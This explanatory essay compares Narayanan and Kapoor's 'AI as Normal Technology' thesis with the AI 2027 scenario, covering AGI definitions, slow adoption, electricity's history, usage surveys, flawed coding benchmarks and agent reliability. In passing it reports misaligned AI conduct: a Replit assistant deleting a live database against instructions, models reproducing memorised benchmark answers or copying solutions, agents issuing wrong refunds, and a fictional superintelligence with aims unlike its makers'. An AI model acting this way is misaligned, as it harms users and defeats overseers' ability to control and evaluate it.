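# AI as an ordinary technology: the case for slow arrival, and how much confidence it can bear

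## What it means to call AI an ordinary technology

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines that do work which otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming, diagnosis and planning. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, public attention has centred on large language models, neural networks trained on very large bodies of text. Some people who study these systems expect AI to surpass human ability within years and, shortly afterwards, to remake the economy or escape human control. Others call AI an ordinary or "normal" technology, meaning that they expect it to be more like electricity or the internet. They expect it to alter most kinds of work over several decades, and they think governments, firms and professions can manage it with the tools they already have.

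The phrase "ordinary technology" covers three separate claims. The slow-capability claim is that AI will not reach general ability for a long time. The slow-impact claim is that AI's effects on the economy and society will take decades even if its abilities grow fast. The control claim is that people can control AI by familiar means, such as regulation, liability, auditing and good security practice, without a scientific breakthrough or emergency powers.

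People often make all three claims together, but none of them follows from the others. A machine could match a good lawyer tomorrow, and courts and law firms could still take twenty years to reorganise around it. The same machine could be useful to a fraudster on the day of its release. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Steady employment figures support the slow-impact claim but have little bearing on what the next model will be able to do. A record test score is evidence against the slow-capability claim only.

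### AGI, strong AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do it, but definitions vary. According to *AGI (disambiguation)*, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg coined and popularised the term in 2002. Goertzel had in mind systems that have some understanding of and control over themselves, and that can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were built. In a 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan sorts current definitions into those that require AGI to resemble a human mind across a range of cognitive dimensions and those that require it to perform a range of economically valuable tasks. A system might well do the economically valuable tasks without resembling a human mind. In *The term AGI is almost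 useless* (2026), Helen Toner recommends that anyone predicting a break with the past name the milestone that will cause it, such as fully automated AI research or AI as adaptable as a person.

"Strong AGI", a stricter term, comes from *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025 whose authors include leading proponents of both the fast and the slow view. The term means something like "humans in the cloud": systems that learn, adapt, generalise to new situations, act on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people can do, only faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The boundary between the two is loose in practice, and *Common Ground* acknowledges that what it calls strong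 AGI is sometimes called superintelligence elsewhere.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate at Princeton, published the best-known version of the slow view, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" in three ways. As a description, it means that present-day AI is a tool, and that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence is neither accurate nor useful for understanding its effects on society. As a prediction, it means that AI will remain a tool for the foreseeable future, with transformative effects arriving over decades. As a prescription, it means that people should treat AI as a tool they can and should control, which they think requires no drastic policy. Someone could accept one of these claims and doubt another, for example by agreeing that today's chatbots are tools but thinking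 it reckless to plan on their staying that way.

The category of "normal" technology includes electricity and the internet, and a technology can be normal and still do a good deal of damage. Derek Thompson, a journalist who discussed the thesis in May 2026, lists some of what is normal for a powerful new technology: financial bubbles, monopolies that governments have to break up or regulate, and workers who lose their jobs while others gain them. When the political scientist Yascha Mounk interviewed Narayanan in 2026, he objected that anything on the scale of electricity still seems rather abnormal. Narayanan answered that retraining and other ordinary policies would be useless if the change came within a year or two, but would have time to work if it were spread over decades. "Normal" therefore describes the pace of the transformation and the kind of response it calls for more than its eventual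 size.

The essay has four parts. Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that inventing AI methods, building products and adopting them each move at their own speed, making the overall process slow. They then describe a future with much more advanced AI in which a growing share of human work consists of controlling it. Third, they argue that accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI systems whose aims depart from what people intend) each call for different remedies if AI is a tool than if it is a rival mind. Finally, they recommend policies that build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

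"AI as Normal Technology" allows that progress may continue beyond the world it describes, but argues that nobody can usefully plan past that point, much as an observer at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have prepared for factories but not for computers. It presents this picture as the "median outcome" and attaches no probabilities to it. Taken literally, a median leaves even odds that events move faster, and the paper does not estimate how much faster or how likely the extreme cases are. That may be enough for describing a worldview, which is the paper's stated aim, but it gives little support to anyone who wants to rule out a fast arrival.

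### What they do not claim

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly because a long causal chain separates a more capable model from any effect on society, and each link gives people a chance to shape the result. Many readers instead took the thesis to be that AI is about to stall, and interest in it surged in August 2025 after OpenAI released GPT-5 and disappointed many users. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called this reaction strange, because they had not predicted that capabilities would stop improving. By their reasoning, a weak new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, nor should a breakthrough make anyone less so. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the same position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but AI's effects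 to be limited by how fast people and organisations change.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say in the guide that their economic and safety arguments are largely different. They argue that better models will not remove the barriers to economic adoption. Their safety argument is that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment (making a system's aims match what its developers and users intend), and that such control does not seem particularly hard. They accept that a reader can coherently agree with the economic argument without accepting the safety argument.

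Narayanan and Kapoor make one exception to their indifference to technical news. In a footnote to the guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. Near the start of his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. This exception is in tension with the advice to ignore breakthroughs. A model that could run a research programme by itself would be a breakthrough, and by their own account it should make their thesis less likely to be right. The advice seems sound for an ordinary product release but too strong as a general rule.

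They do make a version of the slow-capability claim. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. But Narayanan accepts that AGI is "already here" in an economic sense. He thinks today's models could already transform the economy and that only downstream obstacles stand in the way. His slow-capability claim is about AI that thinks like a person or makes people unnecessary.

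### The opposing scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known statement of the fast view, appeared twelve days before the essay, by coincidence. It tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI chiefly to speed up its own AI research. The speedup is expressed as a "progress multiplier", where 1.5 means that the company makes in one week the algorithmic progress that would otherwise take a week and a half. In the story the multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, then climbs to 10 as AI takes over most of the research. By the end of 2027 the company has a superintelligence whose aims do not match those of its makers. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the developers slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimate was later,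 and they warned that the key stretch of the story could run about five times faster or slower.

### Other sceptics, other claims

Several groups doubt the fast view, but they don't all doubt the same part of it. Economists mostly argue that AI's impact will be slow. They study what AI will do to output, wages and employment, and can expect modest effects without having a view on whether a machine will ever match a human mind. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom people in Silicon Valley tend to count as sceptics, consider their own expectations about labour to be at the aggressive end of the range among economists who study the subject.

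Critics of language models object to the very idea of a machine mind, which is the most radical form of the claim that AI capabilities will advance slowly. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, from autumn 2026, argues that the real counter-argument to warnings of superintelligence concerns their framing, not the probabilities. It cites the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, who complains that the news media treat industry insiders as the experts and label critics as sceptics. Such critics may not welcome the word "normal" either. Watters (2026) rejects it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a lecture series on AI in education.

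Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, comes close to the reverse position, since he is relaxed about the danger without holding the slow-capability claim. In the September 2026 interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk noted that Kaplan has at times argued that something like AGI may already exist. Yet Kaplan considers human extinction through AI about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. Kapoor and Narayanan report in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that Thompson accepts slow effects on the labour market, because growth is average and even jobs that looked vulnerable show rising employment and wages. He rejects the control claim, however, because even AI's developers don't foresee the abilities that emerge in areas such as hacking and biology.

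Officials may act on the ordinary-technology view without arguing for it. Thompson's example is a government that lets the chipmaker Nvidia export powerful chips to China, a policy he can understand if AI is a normal technology. Such a government is relying on the control claim and betting that abilities or effects will arrive slowly enough for it to change course, though it may not have examined that bet.

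### The joint statement and the question it leaves

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. The machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted the joint statement with Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the five *AI 2027* authors: Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen.

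Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Until then, when AI takes over a task, the person who did it can probably switch to another. When AI takes over one part of AI research, another part still limits overall progress, so research speeds up but not dramatically. With strong AGI, people could no longer rely on switching tasks, because the AI would also be better at switching to the new one. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore concede that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen add that AI could stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI, particularly if it spends a long time matching top humans in most jobs but not all.

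Some of this agreement follows from the definition of strong AGI. Adoption is slow partly because AI systems are unreliable and do not learn on the job, and strong AGI is by definition as reliable and as quick to learn as the best people. But the concession also limits the slow-impact claim to AI short of strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that strong AGI is not coming soon, so their economic argument depends indirectly on a forecast about capability. The dispute then becomes one about whether strong AGI will arrive, when, and by what route.

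The two groups disagree most clearly about how strong AGI would arrive. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think developers will more likely than not reach it within a decade, through continuous progress that accelerates sharply once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a property of a system and its surroundings together. They do not think a laboratory can produce it by scaling up language models, because it would require a feedback loop with the real world, and the world determines how fast that loop runs. They think their framework could remain useful along the way if strong AGI did arrive that gradually.

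Narayanan had explained the mechanism in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra published in Asterisk. He said a system that books travel can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to learn them by doing real tasks inside real organisations. Cotra asked what would happen if skills learned where data is easy to collect carried over to fields where it is not. This seems to be the right question. If skills transfer well, systems can do much of their learning in a laboratory beforehand, which loosens the speed limit. Otherwise, they will have to learn each occupation separately on the job.

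Ordinary news about AI will do little to settle the disagreement, because both groups expected much of the same news. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single system would outscore the best humans on all the tests that developers were then citing. They also would not be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Automated research would provide more telling evidence, though the two sides would interpret even a success there differently. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan treats recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate dimensions of progress, none of which implies another. He argues that a company might achieve self-improvement in the laboratory and still have to wait 10 to 15 years for the clinical trials of a new drug.

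## Why adoption is expected to take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a delay almost everywhere between a new AI model and its effects on how people work, and a clinical trial is an extreme case of it. They adapt their account of this delay from diffusion-of-innovations theory, a long-standing body of social science about how new practices spread. Diffusion means that a technology comes into regular, productive use, not just that it becomes available.

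### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, the development of new AI methods, from innovation, the development of products that people and firms can use. They also separate adoption, the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product, from diffusion, the wider social process through which adoption rises. Narayanan later presented the essay at a World Bank conference. His slides give four stages, each with an example, a way to measure progress and the obstacles that slow it.

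| Stage | Example | Measure of progress | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Herding around popular ideas |
| Products | AI code editor | Uplift studies (how much better people work with the tool than without it) | Last-mile development work; the gap between ability and reliability |
| Individual use | People creating simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
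| Organisational and legal change | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms; changing laws and norms |

AI researchers tend to focus on popular ideas and neglect unfashionable ones, as they neglected neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as a limit on new methods, but their case depends on the other three stages.

Useful AI products take time to build because the model is only one part of them. Social media recommender systems run on fairly general machine-learning models, but engineers still write the business rules, interface and other components by hand, which can take around a million lines of code. The technology behind the web had mostly settled by the mid-1990s, but developers took another one to two decades to realise the potential of web applications.

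The delay is longer where mistakes do more harm. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, became better at chess than any human in a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic tests and those tests produced better data. This took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of testing could expand on the last. The on-the-job learning that Narayanan described to Cotra is a similar process in office work. Organisations have never written down much of what their staff know, so developers may sometimes have to repeat the process at each firm.

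Once a product exists, people have to find out what it is good for and change their habits. ChatGPT had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, for almost a year, yet fewer than 1% of free users and fewer than 7% of paying users used them on a given day. O'Reilly relays these usage figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the figure for free users as an example of how far use trails ability. But they also report that use of the thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that chooses the model automatically, which weakens the example. Much of the delay seems to have come from a menu that OpenAI could redesign. Some barriers that look like slow human learning are product faults that a company can fix quickly.

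Organisational and legal change is harder to speed up than change in individual habits because many parties have to act together. No single party can modernise air traffic control, for example, and controllers still work with mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous costs. Narayanan and Kapoor think users change slowly but predictably, whereas institutional reform is much more uncertain. This last stage accounts for most of the decades in their forecast.

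### How factories took up electricity

The economic historian Paul David (1990) gave the standard example in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He hoped to persuade economists that the history of the dynamo, which generates electric current, could teach them about the computer revolution then under way.

With electricity, invention and the first products came quickly. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to the History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. Devine's (1983) study of the shift from steam to electric power dates the first use of electric motors in a factory to about 1884. Yet in 1899 only 3% of American homes, and 8% of urban ones, had electric lighting, and steam engines still provided around 80% of the capacity for driving factory machinery. David suggested that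 an observer in 1900 might well have said dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

Factories then took thirty years to change over. The horsepower totals in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* imply that electric motors made up about 5% of American factory power in 1899, 25% in 1909, 55% in 1919 and 82% in 1929. Devine's figure for 1929 is slightly lower, at 78%. In 1914 factories still generated most of the electricity for their motors themselves, but by 1919 they bought most of it.

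The gain in productivity came even later. In *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution*, David and Wright describe a pause of about three decades when American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the capital and labour used. Between 1919 and 1929 the same measure grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

Narayanan and Kapoor, following David, attribute the pause to how factories worked. Steam had tied a whole production line to one engine, and owners who switched to electricity without changing anything else gained little. The large gains came once they redesigned their factories around the logic of the production line. They also had to reorganise the work, give workers more autonomy, and hire and train people differently. Firms had to work out these changes by experiment across many industries, and nobody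 could have planned them all in advance.

This history shows that a very useful technology can take forty years to deliver its benefits, but it is weaker evidence that AI must take as long. Some of the delay was the time needed to build and wire motors, as American manufacturers more than doubled the horsepower installed per production worker between 1899 and 1929. Generative AI reaches most office workers through computers and networks they already have. The horsepower figures don't show how much of the delay came from building and how much from learning to run an electric factory, and mainly the learning is relevant to AI.

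### The sepsis predictor

Safety concerns further delay adoption where errors can ruin lives. Before writing their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 applications in which organisations use machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour and then make decisions about them based on the predictions. These included predictions of criminal risk, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most of the applications relied on decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression on a few hand-picked variables, and Narayanan and Kapoor found no use of transformers, the design behind modern language models. They conclude that adoption in these fields lags decades behind innovation, largely because testers cannot anticipate every situation a complex model will meet in use.

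"AI as Normal Technology" uses a tool from Epic, a hospital software company, as an example of what can go wrong. The tool predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate when Epic validated it internally, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of the model's variables was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. Doctors prescribe these drugs after they suspect sepsis, so in past patients' records the variable reveals the answer. A useful warning has to come before the prescription, when the model doesn't yet have one of its best predictors.

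Epic therefore had a working method and a product that looked good by the available measure, and the fault appeared only in use. This gives hospitals good reason to be cautious, but it is not evidence that they are, because they were already using the tool when it failed. The fault was also a design error that a careful audit could find, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect auditing to get much better. Regulation, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices and the European Union's strict requirements for high-risk AI, is stronger support for their forecast of a long delay. They predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm wherever errors have grave consequences.

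### Counting users and counting hours

Outside such fields, the two camps disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now. Narayanan and Kapoor summarize what they think their opponents get wrong as "Deployment is not diffusion." A company can deploy a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but measuring its diffusion requires knowing how many of them use it, for how long, and for what.

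Narayanan and Kapoor are particularly critical of a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than other well-known services. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were of little use until a person's friends had joined. Spotify was at first open by invitation only, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. Two months is also too short for anyone to have reorganised their work. They add that a year later ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users. They are right that growth had slowed, though doubling in a year is still fast growth.

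Better evidence comes from the first nationally representative American survey of generative AI use, which the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming ran in August 2024. They found that 40% of adults used generative AI, but most used it infrequently, so it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. A count of users gives the same weight to someone who asks for one recipe a month as to a programmer who works with AI all day, so hours better measure how much of the economy's work has changed.

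The economists have repeated the survey every quarter, as they explain in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025). They estimated that 54.6% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI by late 2025, up 10 percentage points in twelve months. That rise implies that the earlier figure was nearer 45% than the 40% first reported, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact size of each increase. According to Poleg, a commentator who charts the series, nearly four in ten employed adults said in the second quarter of 2026 that they had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from roughly three in ten in late 2024. The share of work hours in which people use AI has also risen steadily.

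The survey asks people who used AI at work how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Vistage, a business-advice company, cites the team's estimate that these savings came to 1.6% of all American work hours in early 2025. Respondents can only guess at the hours they would have needed, and they may not remember how long a task used to take. They may also spend an hour saved on a draft correcting it.

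In the newer *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues measured the share of workers in each occupation who use AI, and the share of people doing each task who use AI for it. In a summary for the St. Louis Fed, they call adoption widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, and for more than 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for it. With a threshold of half, the figures fall to 40% of occupations and under 3% of tasks, so AI has become the usual method for very few tasks.

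Surveys give very different estimates of AI adoption. A Federal Reserve staff note, summarised by TechInformed, compares three sources from around the end of 2025. The Census Bureau put adoption at about 18% of firms, Bick and colleagues' survey found that about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and the Atlanta Fed estimated that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures can all be right. Suppose an economy has nine firms with ten employees each and one firm with a thousand, and only the large firm uses AI. Adoption is then 10% by firms and 92% by employees. The Federal Reserve's staff also point to the wording of the questions, how much use counts as adoption, managers who do not know what their staff are doing, and respondents who want to look up to date. Adoption can therefore be made to look slow or fast depending on which figure is quoted.

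Comparisons with earlier technologies have the same problem. Bick, Blandin and Deming reported that generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, whereas personal computers reached 20% within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison ignores hours of use, and that a computer was expensive while a chatbot costs little or nothing. They think it "quite possible" that AI has spread much more slowly than computers did. But they give no figure for hours of computer use, so their objection casts doubt on the comparison without showing that AI has spread more slowly.

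Electricity offers a comparison closer to what they ask for. Electric motors' share of factory horsepower measures how much of the work the new technology did, and the nearest counterpart for AI is the share of work hours it assists. Atack and Bateman's figures put electric motors at about 0.25% of factory power in 1889, about five years after the first factory installed one. Generative AI assisted at least 0.5% of work hours within two years of ChatGPT's release. The comparison is loose, because a motor took over the whole job of driving a machine, while a person still does much of the work in an assisted hour. But it suggests that AI's early spread has been considerably faster than electricity's. If AI is to take as many decades as electricity did, the delay will have to come later, when organisations try to change.

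Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI feels faster than it is because users get each new ability immediately and must keep deciding whether to adopt it. Early users of the internet had years to get used to it while computers became cheaper, connections improved and more websites appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor first dismissed the feeling of speed as a cognitive bias, but they now grant that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk to historians, goes further and calls the adoption of generative AI so far completely normal, even boring. In his account, information spreads, early adopters show others what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is obviously useful. This is a plausible description of how people adopt AI, but it doesn't specify how long adoption takes, since information and learning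 can spread through a profession in two years or in twenty.

### Who sets the pace

Scott Alexander, a doctor who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to the essay in 2025 in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. He argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most conservative adopters, and that the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. He points to Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. After an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced hours of abusive posts. The company took it down briefly, and after it was restored, millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

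The episode shows that some companies will release almost anything. They will set the pace for everyone else only if they can take business from more careful rivals. An online retailer that automates its customer service badly but cheaply may force its competitors to follow. A clinic that automated diagnosis that way would face licensing rules and malpractice suits, and patients could not easily switch to an unlicensed clinic. Alexander's argument therefore seems strong for lightly regulated businesses and much weaker for the fields Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind when they wrote about safety.

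Alexander replies, in effect, that the professions are no exception, because their members are adopting AI without asking their institutions or waiting for them to buy a system. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this matches what he sees among his colleagues in the San Francisco Bay Area, who type in a treatment plan and ask whether anything is missing. He also cites a 2024 study in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year, and a survey in which 62% of programmers already used AI to write code.

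Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point, but they do discuss doctors' use of AI. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that count included routine work such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between that 12% and the other survey's 76% is too wide to be chance, so the two surveys must have asked different questions or reached different doctors. Neither figure measures how often doctors ask a chatbot or how often its answer changes the treatment.

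The two sides disagree less about the behaviour than about its significance. Narayanan and Kapoor think a second opinion is a sensible use of AI, because even an unreliable system can help a doctor catch errors. They consider it very different from letting the machine decide, which liability, professional codes and device regulation discourage. Alexander considers it a deeper and more intimate use of AI than any sepsis score. He has shown that individuals can adopt AI faster than institutions do, but not that institutions no longer matter, since the doctor in his example still sees the same patients, signs the same prescriptions and carries the same liability.

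His most interesting argument is that language models are easier to integrate than earlier prediction tools. A hospital that bought such a tool in the 2010s had to pay for it, connect it to its records and train its staff. A language model is general enough, and enough like a person, that a lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal. On this view, adopting one doesn't require the factory owner's long reorganisation, because it fits into the way people already work. The 2026 data from Bick and colleagues partly support this. They show use in more than 80% of occupations, as one would expect of a tool that needs little installation. But people use AI for only a small fraction of their tasks, and that fraction should be far larger if AI already fitted into most work as easily as a colleague does.

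Alexander can answer that today's systems cannot yet fully replace a paralegal, and that people will use AI more deeply as it improves. The survey data cannot rule this out, because they cover only the AI that people have now. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect much of the shallow use to persist even with better models, since it comes partly from habits, tacit knowledge and rules. If models improve substantially over the next few years and the share of tasks on which most people use AI stays near 3%, the barriers lie mostly outside the models. If the share instead rises quickly with each new release, that would favour Alexander's explanation.

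He also rejects hours as the measure of importance. He notes that the average person spends a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon has transformed shopping. A government official could ask a chatbot for a set of tariff rates in a single session. Alexander suspects, despite the government's denial, that this happened in April 2025, when the formula behind President Trump's tariffs resembled what four popular models recommended. His general point is right, because hours measure how much labour AI has touched and would not register a single piece of bad advice to a powerful person.

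Alexander prefers to look instead at what people are willing to pay, which he says is growing at a historically rapid rate. Spending is a useful check on surveys because people who try a chatbot only out of curiosity will soon stop paying for it. But AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic often quote revenue as an annual rate, calculated by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, and these figures are usually unaudited. Revenue can also grow because a few heavy users, many of them programmers, pay much more. Fast sales growth is therefore good evidence that customers expect value from AI, but much weaker evidence that ordinary firms have reorganised around it.

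Ordinary firms, however, matter little to the fast scenario. Alexander accepts that industry will face higher barriers, especially where it needs robots and refitted factories. He and his colleagues base most of their case on AI companies, governments and armed forces. They cite a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Their evidence on armed forces is $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies, which shows an intention to use AI but little about actual use. AI companies have the fewest obstacles, since they face little regulation and their staff know the tools best. National surveys are badly suited to detecting change in these companies. If 5,000 AI researchers handed all their work to AI, the share of American work hours that involve AI would rise by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

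## Why high test scores may not mean dependable work

AI companies report progress mainly as benchmark scores. If a higher score meant that a model could take over more of a job, Alexander would have good reason to expect people to use AI more deeply as it improves, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it does. In the joint statement in Asterisk, they say the leading benchmarks have "poor construct validity", meaning that the tests don't measure well what people take them to measure. A written driving exam, for example, is a valid test of whether someone knows the rules of the road but a poor test of whether they can drive on ice. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that scores overstate usefulness, but they think it is by less than Narayanan and Kapoor believe.

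A score can be misleading because the test is faulty, or because an average doesn't show how much a system's results vary from one attempt to the next. The difference between what a system can do sometimes and what it does dependably is called the reliability gap.

### Faulty problems in two coding tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024. Each comes from a real bug report in an open-source project. The model gets the report and the code, and its fix has to pass hidden tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own fix. When the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the models or the problems caused the remaining failures.

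OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some hidden tests required details that were not in the bug report. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that used any other name failed.

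OpenAI also found a flaw that raises scores. The problems are public, so the answers may be in models' training data. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible.

The flawed problems in the audit make up about 16% of the full set, so a model with no inside knowledge could hardly score much above 84%. Because the leading models were already close to that limit, their apparent stall near 80% was poor evidence that AI's coding ability was levelling off.

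In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public problems are broken. Human reviewers put the share at 34.1%, and AI agents under human supervision put it at 27.4%. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the problems unsolvable. Other problems were too easy because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

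Even on the lower of OpenAI's two counts of broken problems, only 72.6% of the test is sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Broken problems can explain at most 34 of the 57 percentage points of improvement, even if models failed all of them at the start and passed all of them at the end. The audits support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about what a particular score means, but much of the improvement was probably real.

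### What an average leaves out

Even a sound test usually gives only the share of problems a model solves in a single run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure what that share leaves out. They study agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as browsing the web or changing a booking. An agent can do damage before anyone checks its work. In one case they cite, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

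The Princeton team, which includes Narayanan, borrowed its approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It defined twelve measures under four headings:

- Consistency: whether an agent behaves the same way each time it does a task.
- Robustness: whether it copes with reworded requests and failing tools.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its actual success.
- Safety: how often it breaks the rules, and how much harm results.

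Agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability, as one of the consistency measures shows. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents both have an average success rate of 80%. One solves the same four fifths of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, so its consistency is 1 and users can learn which tasks to give it. The other solves each task on four attempts out of five, which gives it a consistency of 0.36. Its users have to check everything because it could fail on any task.

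Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks, and τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. They dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, and made the agents' tools fail at random.

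Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed on repeat attempts at tasks they could solve, and small models were frequently at least as consistent as large ones. Newer models estimated their success rates more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying their wrong answers. They also broke rules much less often, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

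Two thirds of the overall score's consistency component measures whether an agent takes the same steps and uses the same resources each time, which matters more to an auditor than to a customer waiting for a refund. The score excludes safety, which improved noticeably, because Rabanser and colleagues did not want an average to hide rare disasters. They acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of the work agents do.

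Very high accuracy also guarantees high outcome consistency. An agent that succeeds on 99% of attempts must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.96, however its failures are distributed. Better models will therefore close this part of the gap if they become accurate enough, and how long that takes matters a great deal.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the measure best suited to estimating this. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

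METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the fitted chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take the professionals about two hours, not to how long the model works. METR compares these professionals to new hires or freelancers, because they come to each task without background knowledge.

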